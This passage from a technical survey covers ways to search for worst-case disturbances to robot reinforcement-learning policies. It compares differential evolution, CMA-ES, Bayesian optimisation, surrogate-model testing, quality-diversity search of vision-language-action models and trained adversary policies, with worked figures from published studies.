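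Later studies that apply differential evolution to bodies and motors appear to come from the same laboratory in Chiba. In *四脚歩行ロボット体型に対する敵対的攻撃とランダムノイズに頑健な深層強化学習*, 阿座上, 計良 and 川本 (2023), who also wrote the earlier shape study, searched the lengths of the leg parts of the Unitree A1, a commercial four-legged robot. This time they also tested random bodies. Otomo, Kera and Kawamoto (2023), in *Robust Deep reinforcement learning against adversarial attack and random noise*, searched the motor torques of Ant and the A1. Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control*, used differential evolution to prepare torque faults for further training. All three studies stayed in simulation, although an engineer could try the torque settings found for the A1 on the real robot by scaling its commands.

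## Why the search weakens as parameters multiply

The 2022 studies searched 7 to 19 parameters at a time, but other problems can have many more. Describing Humanoid's posture and motion at the start of an episode takes 24 positions and 23 velocities, or 47 numbers. If each of Ant's eight torques may change by a different amount at each of 1,000 steps, δ has 8,000 components. A search that finds a bad setting of Ant's eight motor gains may find nothing in these larger problems with the same budget, partly because of geometry and partly because of how differential evolution builds its candidates.

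Suppose the policy fails only when each of the D parameters lies in one particular fifth of its range. A uniformly random setting meets that condition with probability 0.2^D, which is about 2.6 in a million for D = 8 and 1.3 in a trillion for D = 17. Random search would need about 390,000 settings on average in the first case, and no realistic search could evaluate enough settings in the second. The number of corners of the parameter space also grows, from 256 to 131,072.

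Real searches are often easier than this, because many parameters may not matter. If only three of 17 gains have to lie in a particular fifth of their ranges, a random draw has a 0.8 per cent chance of meeting the condition. The return may also drop a little each time another parameter enters its harmful fifth. Differential evolution can then find harmful values a few at a time, while random search has to draw them all at once. But differential evolution loses this advantage if the return stays flat until every parameter is in its harmful fifth. That may have happened with Humanoid's 17 torques, where differential evolution only matched random search.

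### Too few candidates to span the box

A best/1 mutant is δ_best + Fδ_r1 − Fδ_r2. The weights 1, F and −F sum to 1, so the mutant lies in the affine hull of the population, the smallest flat space containing all its members. For two candidates this is a line, and for three it is normally a plane. NP candidates span at most NP − 1 dimensions. Sepesy Maučec and Brest (2019) point out in *A review of the recent use of Differential Evolution* that covering D dimensions therefore takes at least D + 1 candidates. With D or fewer, mutation alone stays within one lower-dimensional slice of the box for the whole search.

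Crossover loosens this limit. Suppose every candidate in a two-parameter search has two equal components, as in (0.01, 0.01) and (0.03, 0.03). Every mutant then has equal components too, for example (0.04, 0.04). But crossover can take the first component from this mutant and the second from the target (0.01, 0.01), which gives a trial with unequal components, (0.04, 0.01). Clipping can have the same effect when it changes only some components. Both operations act on each component separately, so the search can still work poorly with a small population when several parameters have to change together.

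Azakami and colleagues used two candidates per parameter, which is enough to span the box at the start. SciPy's default of 15 per parameter is well above the minimum, which is one more than the number of parameters. For 8,000 parameters, however, even that minimum is 8,001 candidates.

Clipping also interferes more with the search as D grows. If each component of a mutant has a 38 per cent chance of falling outside the box, as in the earlier example, a mutant with 17 parameters has six or seven such components on average, and fewer than one mutant in 3,000 has none. Kononova and colleagues list a changed search direction among the effects of such corrections.

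### Crossover when parameters interact

Binomial crossover takes an average of 1 + CR(D − 1) components from the mutant, according to Opara and Arabas's survey of the theory, *Differential Evolution* (2019). At CR = 0.7, that is 5.9 components when D = 8 and about 700 when D = 1,000.

When parameters act independently, a low crossover rate (CR), which changes only a few at a time, works well because selection can accept or reject each change almost separately. If a trial changes 700 parameters at once, some changes help and others hurt, and a single score cannot separate their effects. But a low CR fails when parameters interact. For example, a robot might fall only when six particular gains change together. The probability that crossover takes all six from the mutant is about CR⁶, which is 53 per cent at CR = 0.9, 12 per cent at 0.7 and one in a million at 0.1.

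A comparison of two kinds of crossover by Sepesy Maučec and Brest illustrates the trade-off. They ran the original algorithm (rand/1, CR = 0.9, 100 candidates) with each kind on 15 test functions of 1,000 variables. At this setting, binomial crossover takes about 900 components from the mutant, while exponential crossover, an older alternative, takes a run of about 10 neighbouring components on average. After 3 million evaluations, exponential crossover had done better on all three functions whose variables act independently. On one of these, whose minimum is zero, it reached 0.014 and binomial crossover reached 994,000. Binomial crossover did better on eight of the other twelve functions.

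The effect of binomial crossover also depends on which parameters the user chooses to describe the body. Suppose the walker falls because one thigh is longer than the other. If the parameters are the two thigh lengths, crossover may take one from the mutant and the other from the target, and so lose the difference that made the mutant harmful. If the parameters are instead the average of the two lengths and their difference, the difference is a single parameter that crossover cannot split. Mutation alone produces the same bodies under either description. An engineer who suspects an imbalance can therefore search over averages and differences, as long as the program converts them back to lengths before applying the bounds.

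Setting CR to 1 removes the dependence on the coordinate axes, because every trial is then a pure mutant. But it also confines every trial to the population's affine hull again and reduces variety. With seven lengths, crossover can produce up to 127 different trials from one mutant and one target, but only one when CR = 1. Opara and Arabas describe another remedy, where crossover exchanges components along the directions in which the population is spread out.

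### The cost of a larger population

If the population grows in proportion to D, so does the number of episodes per generation. The table shows the settings from the walker search and from Otomo and colleagues applied to larger problems.

| Parameters | D | Episodes per generation (2 per parameter, M = 50) | Episodes per generation (15 per parameter, M = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant's motor gains | 8 | 800 | 12,000 |
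| Humanoid's motor gains | 17 | 1,700 | 25,500 |
| Humanoid's starting state | 47 | 4,700 | 70,500 |
| Ant's torques at every step | 8,000 | 800,000 | 12,000,000 |

At the simulation speed assumed earlier for Ant, one generation in the last row would take about an hour with the smaller population and 14 hours with the larger one.

A larger problem usually needs more generations too. In D dimensions, a random step typically moves only about 1/√D of its length in any one useful direction. That is 35 per cent for 8 parameters, 15 per cent for 47 and 1 per cent for 8,000. Differential evolution does better than random steps because its steps are differences between population members, which follow the shape of the population, but the population first has to acquire that shape. If the number of generations also grew in proportion to D, going from 8 parameters to 47 would multiply the total computation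 by about 35.

There is no firm rule for how many candidates are enough. Advice cited by Sun and colleagues ranges from 2 to 40 per parameter, or 34 to 680 candidates for Humanoid's gains. Alić et al. (2019) describe an earlier comparison of populations with 2 to 10 candidates per parameter, in which small populations with a greedy mutation formula converged quickly but too early. Best/1 is a greedy formula, so it is risky for a search limited to two candidates per parameter.

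One compromise is to start with many candidates and discard the worst ones as the search narrows. A population that shrinks steadily from 255 to 4 uses about half the episodes of one that stays at 255 for the same number of generations. The search should score candidates again before choosing which to drop.

### Results on test functions

Most evidence about large D comes from competitions at the IEEE Congress on Evolutionary Computation. *A Longitudinal Analysis of the CEC Single-Objective Competitions (2010–2024)* (Novák, Bezděk and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the 2010 competition, on functions of 1,000 variables, classic differential evolution came ninth out of ten with CR = 0.9 and last with CR = 0.

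Adaptive versions of differential evolution adjust F and CR during the search. Guo, Ma and colleagues (2024) explain in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Selection* that jDE draws new values at random and keeps those that produced a better candidate. JADE, which introduced the current-to-pbest/1 formula, adjusts the values using the history of the search. Its successor SHADE stores statistics of successful values in a memory, and L-SHADE adds a shrinking population. L-SHADE won the main competition in 2014, and algorithms derived from it won in the next two years. Novák and colleagues attribute these wins partly to a change in the test functions. From 2014 the organisers rotated most of them, which makes the variables interact, and L-SHADE could respond by moving CR towards 1.

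These later competitions are closer to robot searches in size, with the 2017 one using 10 to 100 variables. But Guo and colleagues warn that the rules added for adaptation bring new settings and can overfit to particular problems. Noise also makes adaptation harder. When a trial and its target are equally good, the trial wins about half the time by luck, and the algorithm then records the trial's F and CR as successful and learns from them.

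At 1,000 variables, adaptation can greatly improve or worsen the result. Sepesy Maučec and Brest compared sixteen advanced algorithms with the original differential evolution and found a different winner on almost every function. One of the sixteen, jDEsps, combines adaptation with a varying population and local search. On one function it reached 4.55, while the original got no lower than 1.06 million. On another, whose groups of variables overlap, it did worse, ending at 31 billion compared with 4.5 billion for the original.

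Other methods divide the problem. Cooperative coevolution splits the variables into groups and searches one group at a time while the rest keep their best values so far. To score a candidate for one group, the program inserts its values into the full vector. The method needs groups that affect the result separately. Differential grouping looks for them by checking whether the effect of changing variable i depends on variable j:

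$$\Delta_{ij}=\big[f(\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{h}_i+\mathbf{h}_j)-f(\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{h}_j)\big]-\big[f(\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{h}_i)-f(\mathbf{x})\big]$$

Here **h**ᵢ changes only variable i. If variables i and j contribute separate terms to f, Δᵢⱼ is zero. Testing all pairs of 1,000 variables takes about 500,000 evaluations.

CMA-ES instead models interactions by learning a covariance matrix, which has D(D + 1)/2 distinct entries for D parameters, or 153 for 17 parameters and about 32 million for 8,000. Sep-CMA-ES learns only the D entries on the diagonal. In *Advancing CMA-ES with Learning-Based Cooperative Coevolution for Scalable Optimization* (2025), sep-CMA-ES ended with an error about one-fiftieth that of ordinary CMA-ES on a 1,000-variable function without interactions. Ignoring interactions can help it learn faster, but it also makes it perform poorly on functions where they matter.

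*WCC* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2026), the newest of these comparisons, uses the same 15 functions with 1.5 million evaluations. Its method, WCC-MMES, uses a trained controller to switch between searching the variables in groups and searching them all together. DG2-CMAES combines differential grouping with CMA-ES, CC-SHADE is a cooperative version of SHADE, and MMES is an evolution strategy that does not split the variables. The table also includes the original algorithm with binomial crossover from Sepesy Maučec and Brest, which had twice as many evaluations. All minima are zero, so lower values are better.

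| Interactions among the 1,000 variables | Original DE | CC-SHADE | DG2-CMAES | MMES | WCC-MMES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9 × 10⁵ | 1.9 × 10⁵ | 7.4 × 10⁻²⁰ | 8.0 × 10⁵ | 2.2 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Within separate groups | 4.7 × 10¹³ | 2.1 × 10¹⁴ | 4.6 × 10⁹ | 4.2 × 10¹¹ | 4.0 × 10⁹ |
| Within overlapping groups | 4.5 × 10⁹ | 3.2 × 10⁹ | 9.1 × 10¹⁰ | 9.4 × 10⁶ | 5.6 × 10⁶ |
| Among all variables | 4.1 × 10⁷ | 1.2 × 10⁷ | 6.3 × 10¹³ | 5.9 × 10⁶ | 2.3 × 10⁶ |

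DG2-CMAES performs very well when the variables are separable and very poorly otherwise. In the last row, its error is about ten million times that of MMES, and even the original differential evolution has a much lower error. The controller in WCC-MMES learned to avoid this problem by searching mostly by groups on the separable functions and mostly with MMES on the last one.

### From test functions to simulators

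These scores are a poor guide to how close a robot search will get to its minimum. A competition allows 1,500 to 3,000 noise-free evaluations per variable, while the walker search had 200 noisy ones per length. Averaging 50 episodes for each of 3 million evaluations would take 150 million episodes, or about a week at Ant's speed. An error of 10⁻²⁰ also can't be measured when each score has a standard error of 71.

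Noise affects grouping most directly. With 17 parameters, testing every pair takes only 154 scores, or 7,700 episodes at M = 50. But Δᵢⱼ combines four averages, so with σ = 500 its standard error is 141, and the test would miss many interactions smaller than about 300 points of return. Qiu and colleagues list precise evaluations and separability as assumptions of cooperative coevolution. A walking robot probably violates both, since any part that contributes to a fall affects how much the others matter.

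Rankings of optimization methods may not transfer even from one set of noise-free functions to another. *A Learning-Based Cooperative Coevolution Framework for Heterogeneous Large-Scale Global Optimization* (2026) combined different kinds of subproblem into single problems of up to 3,000 variables. It found that a grouping method with a strong record on the usual test functions was nearly useless on these problems. Robot parameters are also mixed, since they include lengths, masses and frictions.

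The harm from splitting interacting parameters is more likely to carry over, because it follows from how the method works. For 17 to 50 parameters, it is reasonable to try an adaptive version that searches all parameters together, or ordinary best/1 with CR raised to 0.9, and to compare either with random search at the same number of episodes. For thousands of parameters, these results give little reason to expect success with a noisy simulator, and it is better to reduce D.

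### Reducing the number of parameters

The engineer can first screen out parameters that hardly affect the return. Morris screening changes one parameter at a time, as in the earlier check, but starts from many random settings instead of the nominal one. It then averages the absolute changes in score for each parameter. With 47 parameters and 20 starting settings, this requires 960 scores, or 48,000 episodes at M = 50.

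Noise inflates these averages. If the difference between two scores has a standard error of 100, a parameter with no effect will still show an average absolute change of about 80. Adding a dummy parameter that the simulator ignores shows how much change noise alone produces. Screening can also drop a parameter that matters only in rare combinations. If a fall requires six gains to be in the worst third of their ranges, moving one of them has an effect only when the other five are already in their worst thirds. The chance that at least one of 20 random starting settings meets this condition is about 8 per cent.

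Tying the left and right sides reduces the walker's seven lengths to four, but the search would then have missed the imbalance that made the walker fall. In the worst body that Azakami and colleagues found, the changes on the two sides nearly cancel. The left and right changes average 0.04 per cent for the thighs, 0.4 per cent for the lower legs and −0.14 per cent for the feet. The closest body a tied search could have reached has the longer torso but almost nominal legs and feet. Tying would have done less harm in the thickness search, where all seven parts grew by 2.1 to 4.9 per cent.

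A safer reduction keeps the four shared lengths and adds a fifth parameter for imbalance, which lengthens every part on the right and shortens the matching part on the left. These five parameters can describe a body with thighs and lower legs close to those in the worst case, but not one whose right thigh and left lower leg are too long while the opposite thigh and lower leg are normal.

Disturbances that vary over time need a different kind of reduction. Instead of a separate value for every step, the search can combine K fixed curves:

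$$\delta_i(t)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}a_{ik}\,\varphi_k(t)$$

Here φ_k(t) is the k-th curve, and the search chooses only its weight a_ik for each motor i. With five curves, the search chooses 40 values for Ant instead of 8,000. The program should apply the bound to the sum δᵢ(t), because curves that are each within the bound may add up to more than it where they overlap.

The search can only find disturbances that the curves can represent. An Ant episode lasts 50 seconds, so five smooth bumps spread over it are each about ten seconds wide, and no combination of them produces a shove lasting a fifth of a second. Ten numbers can describe one such shove: its start time, its duration and its strength at each motor. A search over those ten numbers would miss pairs of shoves that are harmful only together. Also, because episodes start randomly, a shove at a fixed time step hits the robot at a different point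 in its stride in each episode. Triggering the shove when a particular foot lands would avoid this.

Terrain can also be described with fewer parameters. A grid of 100 by 100 heights has 10,000 parameters, while ten bumps, each with an x and y position, a height and a width, have 40. A search over the bumps can find slopes and hollows that disrupt the policy, but it will never test a sharp kerb unless someone adds kerbs as a separate shape.

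The last remedy is to search in stages, first with a few parameters and then with more. However, an early stage can settle on values that look harmless in isolation. Suppose the walker scores 4,000 on every body except those with both a long right thigh and a short left one. Varying the right thigh alone doesn't change the score, so the search may leave it near its nominal length. Varying the left thigh then doesn't change the score either. Sepesy Maučec and Brest describe the general form of this problem in cooperative coevolution, which tends to stop at a Nash equilibrium, a point where changing any single group of parameters brings no improvement.

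Whichever reduction the engineer chooses, the final stage should vary all the parameters again and include the worst setting found so far in its first population. In SciPy, the engineer can pass this setting as `x0`. The other candidates should cover the whole box and number more than D, so that the search can move in the directions that the reduction removed.

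## When another search method is the better choice

Differential evolution works best with a modest number of fixed parameters and a simulator that can run tens of thousands of episodes. In other situations, a different method may need less computation or give a more useful answer than a single worst setting. The evidence for this is indirect and comes from how each alternative works and how it performed against other methods. None of the comparisons below tested differential evolution, and the 2022 study on Ant and Humanoid compared it only with random search and finite-difference descent.

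### A few continuous parameters that interact

CMA-ES replaces the population with a normal distribution. In each generation it draws λ settings:

$$\boldsymbol{\delta}^{(k)}\sim\mathcal{N}(\mathbf{m},\,\sigma^2\mathbf{C}),\qquad k=1,\dots,\lambda$$

Here **m** is the centre of the distribution, σ the overall step size and **C** the covariance matrix that sets its shape. The program scores the settings and moves **m** to a weighted average of the better half. It then changes **C** so that steps like the successful ones become more likely, and increases σ if recent moves of the centre pointed the same way or decreases it if they cancelled out. If the walker falls when its right thigh is long and its left thigh short, the distribution stretches in that direction, and new settings tend to change both lengths together, with no crossover to separate them.

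When there are few parameters, **C** is quick to learn and populations can be small. A common default is 4 + 3 ln D, rounded down, which gives a population of 9 for the walker's seven lengths. The 1,400 trials of the walker search would then allow 155 generations, compared with 13 for differential evolution at SciPy's default population of 105. But a single bell-shaped cloud settles in one region. If the walker falls over with parameters from two separate corners of the box, one run will probably find only one of them, so restarting from several centres is worthwhile.

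*Eva-VLA* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) used CMA-ES to test vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. It ran separate searches over an object's rotation (three angles), the lighting (two coordinates, a radius and an intensity) and the position of an ordinary image, such as a barcode, on the table (two coordinates). Each search ran for 50 iterations and drew 10 settings per iteration.

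Their score combines a measure of how much the robot's actions change with a bonus for failure:

$$L=-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos\big(A^{i}_{\text{clean}},A^{i}_{\text{adv}}\big)+w\cdot\mathbb{1}_{\text{fail}}$$

The vectors are the model's actions at step i in the original and altered scenes. Their cosine is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they are opposite, so the first part of the score rises as the actions diverge. This part lets the search rank settings even when the robot succeeds in all of them. A robot can often complete a task with different movements, so the large weight w makes any failure score higher than a success reached that way. Computing the score requires the model's actions and the outcome, but not access to its network.

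The table gives failure rates in per cent, averaged over four groups of simulated tasks. Each pair lists the rate under random settings first, then the rate under optimised settings.

| Model | Unaltered scene | Rotation | Lighting | Image on table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 23.5 | 56.0 / 83.0 | 38.0 / 63.0 | 33.0 / 71.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 | 42.0 / 68.0 | 26.0 / 48.0 | 21.0 / 56.0 |
| UniVLA | 7.3 | 49.5 / 88.0 | 12.5 / 34.5 | 14.3 / 63.8 |
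| π0.5 | 4.0 | 35.0 / 86.0 | 5.0 / 12.0 | 12.0 / 46.0 |

The optimised settings are much worse than typical random ones. However, the random figures appear to be averages, not the worst of 500 random settings, so they don't show that CMA-ES beats random search with the same number of evaluations. Liu and colleagues show that the harmful settings are specific. When they widened the final distribution of rotations tenfold, π0.5's failure rate on one group of tasks fell from 98 to 18 per cent, the same as with random rotations. Still, if harmful rotations filled only 1 per cent of the range, 500 random draws would have a 99 per cent chance of including at least one, so random search may be good enough with three parameters.

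The rotation search also allowed any orientation, such as a cup lying on its side. Some orientations may make a task hard for any policy, which would inflate the failure rates.

Liu and colleagues then trained π0.5 further on the settings they had found. This reduced its failure rate under optimised rotation from 85.8 to a still high 56.8 per cent, and raised its failure rate in unaltered scenes only from 4.0 to 5.0 per cent.

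### Episodes that take a long time

A search of 70,000 episodes takes minutes in a fast simulator but 24 days at 30 seconds per episode. When episodes are this slow, a surrogate model can predict the outcomes of tests so that the program runs real episodes only for the most promising settings.

Bayesian optimisation builds its surrogate during the search. After some initial tests, it fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, that gives a predicted return μ(δ) and an uncertainty s(δ) for every setting. One common rule is to test next the setting with the lowest value of

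$$a(\boldsymbol{\delta})=\mu(\boldsymbol{\delta})-\kappa\,s(\boldsymbol{\delta})$$

where κ controls how much uncertainty counts. Suppose κ = 2, and the model predicts 2,000 ± 100 for one setting and 2,500 ± 600 for another. Their values are 1,800 and 1,300, so the program tests the second one, even though its predicted return is higher. The program then refits the model with the new result.

Bayesian optimization with a Gaussian process usually suits a budget of up to a few hundred tests and no more than about 20 parameters. The computation for an ordinary Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of tests. It also usually relies on the return changing smoothly, so it poorly describes a walker whose return drops from 4,000 to 300 when a leg becomes slightly longer. A safety margin is often a better quantity to model than the return.

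Another source of data is the log from the policy's own training, which records each episode's configuration, such as a starting posture or the shape of a road, and whether the policy failed. Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, used such logs in their tool INDAGO. It discards the earliest episodes, because an untrained policy fails almost everywhere, and fits a classifier to the rest. It then uses hill climbing or a genetic algorithm to find the configuration with the highest predicted chance of failure before running the simulator.

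In tests on policies that park a car, make Humanoid walk from a disturbed starting posture, and drive a car along a track, INDAGO found 50 per cent more failures than an earlier method that generates many random configurations and picks the one with the highest predicted chance of failure. INDAGO's classifiers were not very accurate. For parking, only 24 per cent of the configurations that the classifier flagged were real failures, and it missed 83 per cent of the failures in the test data. A weak classifier can still help if the configurations it picks for simulation fail more often than average.

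Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DREAMTEST*, replaced the classifier with a world model, a neural network that predicts how an episode unfolds. It learns from the observations, actions and rewards that INDAGO's classifier ignores. For a new configuration, it generates K imagined episodes, including the policy's actions, without running either the simulator or the policy. The configuration's score is

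$$s(c)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_t p_{k,t}\,\hat y_{k,t}$$

Here p_{k,t} is the predicted probability that imagined episode k ends at step t, and ŷ_{k,t} is the predicted probability that this ending is a failure. Suppose an imagined drive has a 70 per cent chance of ending at step 40, with a 0.9 chance of that being a crash, and a 30 per cent chance of reaching the end of the track, with a 0.1 chance of that counting as a failure. Its score is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. The search only uses the score to rank configurations, so it need not be an accurate probability.

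Each method could check 50 configurations in the simulator. Xu and colleagues counted only failures not already recorded in the log. The best version of DreamTest found an average of 14.5 for parking, 21.5 for Humanoid and 12.2 for driving. The best competing methods found 11.2, 17.6 and 6.8, so DreamTest found 29, 22 and 79 per cent more. The difference on Humanoid could be due to chance (p = 0.10). In all three cases, DreamTest averaged the predictions of ten world models. For Humanoid and driving, the best search was also the simplest, which scored 3,000 random configurations and checked those with the highest scores.

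Xu and colleagues also found that some labels in the training log no longer held for the finished policy. When they reran recorded configurations with that policy, 2 per cent of the labels changed for parking, 8 per cent for Humanoid and 10 per cent for driving. In parking, where failures were rare, about three in five of the recorded failures no longer occurred. Learning during training cannot explain all the changes, because in driving more labels changed from pass to failure than from failure to pass. Randomness in the simulator may account for some of these, since each label came from a single run. Anyone who uses a training log should therefore rerun at least the recorded failures before treating them as weaknesses of the finished policy.

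Starting a search from known failures can also waste the budget on repeats. On average, DreamTest's genetic algorithm found 36.8 failures per run in driving, but 33.0 were exact copies of failures in the log.

These surrogates save time only when episodes are slow to simulate. Training one world model took about 20 minutes for parking or Humanoid and an hour for driving, and the ensemble needs ten models. The ensemble then takes about 10 milliseconds to score a configuration. Running the test would be quicker for a humanoid, since simulating a 300-step episode takes about 5 milliseconds at the speed Jia and Wu measured on 16 processor threads, excluding the policy's own computation.

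The log must also contain variation in the parameters being searched. Azakami and colleagues searched limb lengths that the walker had not met in training, and a log of episodes with a single body contains no information about the effect of a longer thigh. Bayesian optimisation avoids this problem by collecting its own data. *DREAMTEST* includes a Gaussian process (listed as Kriging) among the competing surrogates, but fits it once to the training log instead of updating it after each test, so the Gaussian process's weak results are not evidence against Bayesian optimisation.

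### Rare failures and flat returns

A well-trained policy may fail in only one test in a thousand and earn the same return in all the others. Those equal returns give a search method no information about which parameters are closer to causing a failure. In Cart Pole, for example, where a policy balances a pole on a moving cart, every episode that lasts 500 steps has a return of 500.

Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, propose Prior Random Testing, which does not use returns. It places each new test far from earlier ones, beginning with the region that the engineer expects to be hardest. If a parameter ranges from 0 to 1 and earlier tests used 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7, the next value will be close to 1, which is 0.3 from its nearest neighbour. The one after that will be close to 0.5, which is 0.2 from its nearest neighbours.

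With several parameters, the method first sets the one with the widest gap. It then keeps only the earlier tests with similar values of that parameter and finds the widest gap among them in the remaining parameters. The early tests therefore fall mostly at the extremes. If the engineer expects the hardest cases in the middle of a range, a mapping can swap the middle with the edges.

Lin and colleagues used policies that failed in 56 to 226 of 100,000 random tests. The table shows the number of tests up to the first failure, averaged over 20 repetitions. MDPFuzz and CureFuzz are fuzzers, programs that generate tests by altering earlier ones. Both fuzzers and the quality-diversity method use returns to guide the search.

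| Task | Prior Random Testing | Random | Quality-diversity | MDPFuzz | CureFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 63 | 492 | 1,617 | 2,341 | 2,183 |
| Lunar Lander | 70 | 533 | 567 | 616 | 614 |
| Mountain Car | 444 | 2,177 | 656 | 96 | 1,502 |
| Humanoid | 525 | 1,261 | 1,789 | 1,268 | 1,117 |

In Cart Pole, the failures lay near the edge of the parameter range, where Prior Random Testing samples first. The methods guided by returns did worse than random testing because they kept altering earlier tests, which explores less of the range than drawing new ones, and because tied returns could not usefully guide the search.

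Mountain Car is different because its return helps a fuzzer find failures. The car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, and it loses a point for every step. Starting positions and speeds near the failures lead to slow successes, so a fuzzer that selects for low returns moves towards the failures. Prior Random Testing also started in the wrong place, because Lin and colleagues expected the hardest start to be in the valley, at position −0.5 with no speed, but the failures were near −0.3.

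MDPFuzz's lead is smaller than the figures of 96 and 444 suggest, because the count apparently excludes the 2,000 random episodes that both fuzzers received first. The policy had succeeded in all of those episodes. Someone who had to run them would have found the first failure sooner with Prior Random Testing.

On Humanoid, the advantage of Prior Random Testing over CureFuzz and the quality-diversity method could be due to chance. With 47 parameters, the box has far too many corners to test them all.

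With seven limb lengths, however, the box has only 128 corners. Running 50 episodes at each corner takes 6,400 episodes, or 9 per cent of the walker budget. The engineer can test them all and include the worst in the first population of a differential evolution search.

### Many different failures

Searching for the lowest return usually ends with one setting or a cluster of similar ones. An engineer who wants to know all the ways a policy fails needs a more varied collection. Quality-diversity search divides possible behaviours into cells and keeps the worst setting found in each. For the walker, the cells could be defined by when it falls and its torso angle as it does. The program alters a stored setting, runs the policy, and finds the cell that matches the resulting behaviour. It stores the new setting there if the cell is empty or if the new setting has a lower return than the current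 one. A body that makes the walker fall backwards after ten seconds is therefore kept, even if another makes it fall forwards at once.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, applied this to 25 parameters, including object positions, camera pose, lighting and colours. Their cells form a grid of 100 by 100 and group scenes by the model's internal activations at the start of an episode, so this version needs access to the network. CMA-ES proposes the settings and receives the score

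$$\Delta=\hat P_{\text{fail}}-t_{\text{cell}},\qquad t_{\text{cell}}\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,t_{\text{cell}}+\alpha\max(\hat P_{\text{fail}},t_{\text{cell}})$$

where P̂_fail is the failure rate over four episodes, and the threshold t_cell starts at zero. With α = 0.1, the first setting in a cell with a failure rate of 0.75 scores 0.75. After ten such settings the threshold has risen to 0.49, so the next one scores only 0.26. This pushes the search towards cells where it has found fewer failures.

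One study compared a quality-diversity search with plain CMA-ES and random sampling, using 3,200 episodes for each. For two of the three models, plain CMA-ES found about as many failure settings as the quality-diversity search, but its settings clustered around a few configurations. For π0.5, the most robust model, the quality-diversity search found more settings, and more varied ones. Further training on the varied settings raised one model's average success rate from 61 to 79 per cent, compared with 65 per cent after training on the settings from plain CMA-ES. For π0.5 the difference was small, at 81 against 79 per cent.

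This search does not look for the worst case, because Zhao and colleagues wanted successful episodes for training and gave a score of zero to any setting where all four episodes failed. A setting with a true failure rate of 80 per cent has a 41 per cent chance of failing all four episodes, so the search often discards severe failures. Anyone who wants the worst setting in each cell should remove that rule and check separately whether the task is still possible.

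The choice of cells also determines which failures count as different. The quality-diversity method that Lin and colleagues tested found many Cart Pole failures, but most were concentrated in a few areas, and the method missed a group that began with the cart far to the left and almost still.

Another way to get variety is to make it a second objective. In *The Pursuit of Diversity*, Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025) extended INDAGO to prefer configurations that are both likely to fail and far from those already selected. The extended version found up to 83 per cent more distinct failures in driving and 40 per cent more in parking. More elaborate ways of choosing which stored settings to alter may not be worth the effort. In *From Admission to Retention*, Calamita, Mendicini and colleagues (2026) tried favouring settings whose descendants seemed likely to remain in the archive. A moderate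 preference did no better than choosing uniformly at random, and a strong one did worse.

### Disturbances that change during an episode

When a disturbance has too many components to search directly, the alternative is to train a second policy, called an adversary, while the policy under test stays fixed. At each step, the adversary observes the robot and chooses the next push or sensor error. It is trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for causing failures. The number of weights to learn doesn't depend on the length of the episode, and the adversary can time a push to the robot's stride.

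In the 2024 study of ANYmal, Shi and colleagues first tested a simple walking controller with four standard kinds of push, limited to 100 newtons along each axis. None caused a fall in 1,000 trials. An adversary with the same limits made the robot fall every time. The researchers also gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to topple the robot with a joystick, and only three succeeded.

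The adversary's reward needed careful design. The adversary lost a point for every step that the robot stayed up and gained extra reward when the robot tilted, shook or exceeded its torque limits. When Shi and colleagues instead gave it the negative of the controller's reward, it made the robot walk badly but not fall, because a fall ended the episode with a reward of zero, while the controller's penalties for walking badly kept adding to the adversary's reward.

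When applied alone within the set limits, orientation errors, misleading commands and forces on the feet did not make a robot with a more robust controller fall, but any two together did. On the real robot, misleading commands combined with orientation errors of up to 3 degrees unbalanced the robot, but the same combination with errors of up to 2 degrees did not. A search that varied one kind of disturbance at a time would have missed this weakness.

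This method requires a full training run for each adversary and access to the robot's state at every step. Each run also tended to settle on one type of attack, so Shi and colleagues had to change the reward to find others, such as making the robot's body hit its own leg. Without a penalty to keep the disturbances smooth, the adversary switched abruptly between extreme values, which real sensor errors rarely do.

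*Keep on Going* (2025) also limits when the adversary may act. The adversary alters a humanoid's observations and actions at only a few critical moments. The reasoning is that much of a constant disturbance is wasted while the robot is stable.

### Matching the method to the problem

The limits in this table are approximate. If two methods seem suitable, the engineer can run both on the same policy with the same number of episodes and rescore the settings they find.

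| Situation | Method | Main costs and limits |
|---|---|---|
| About 5 to 20 fixed parameters, fast simulator | Differential evolution | Tens of thousands of episodes; usually one worst setting |
| Up to about 10 continuous parameters that interact | CMA-ES | Restarts to find separate failure regions |
| Slow episodes, no useful training log | Bayesian optimisation | Up to a few hundred tests; poor fit to abrupt drops in return |
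| Slow episodes, log with varied settings | INDAGO or DreamTest | Minutes to hours of model training; reruns to correct stale labels |
| Rare failures, nearly all returns equal | Prior Random Testing | Tens to hundreds of tests in the four tasks above; relies on a good guess about the hardest region |
| Many different failures wanted | Quality-diversity search | Episodes spread over many cells; results depend on how the engineer defines them |
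| Disturbances that change during an episode | Adversary trained by reinforcement learning | A training run for each type of attack; access to the robot's state at every step |

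## Checking that a reported worst case is real

A search ends with a setting δ̂ and its average return. Because the minimum over the box cannot exceed the value at any point in it,

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}J(\pi,\delta)\ \le\ J(\pi,\hat\delta)$$

J(π, δ̂) is an estimate. Suppose 1,000 fresh episodes at δ̂ average 700, with a standard error of 16. With 95 per cent confidence, the expected return at δ̂ is below 726, and so is the true minimum over the box, which cannot be higher than the return at δ̂. More episodes at δ̂ would tighten this upper limit, but they could not give a lower limit on the minimum, because they contain no information about the rest of the box.

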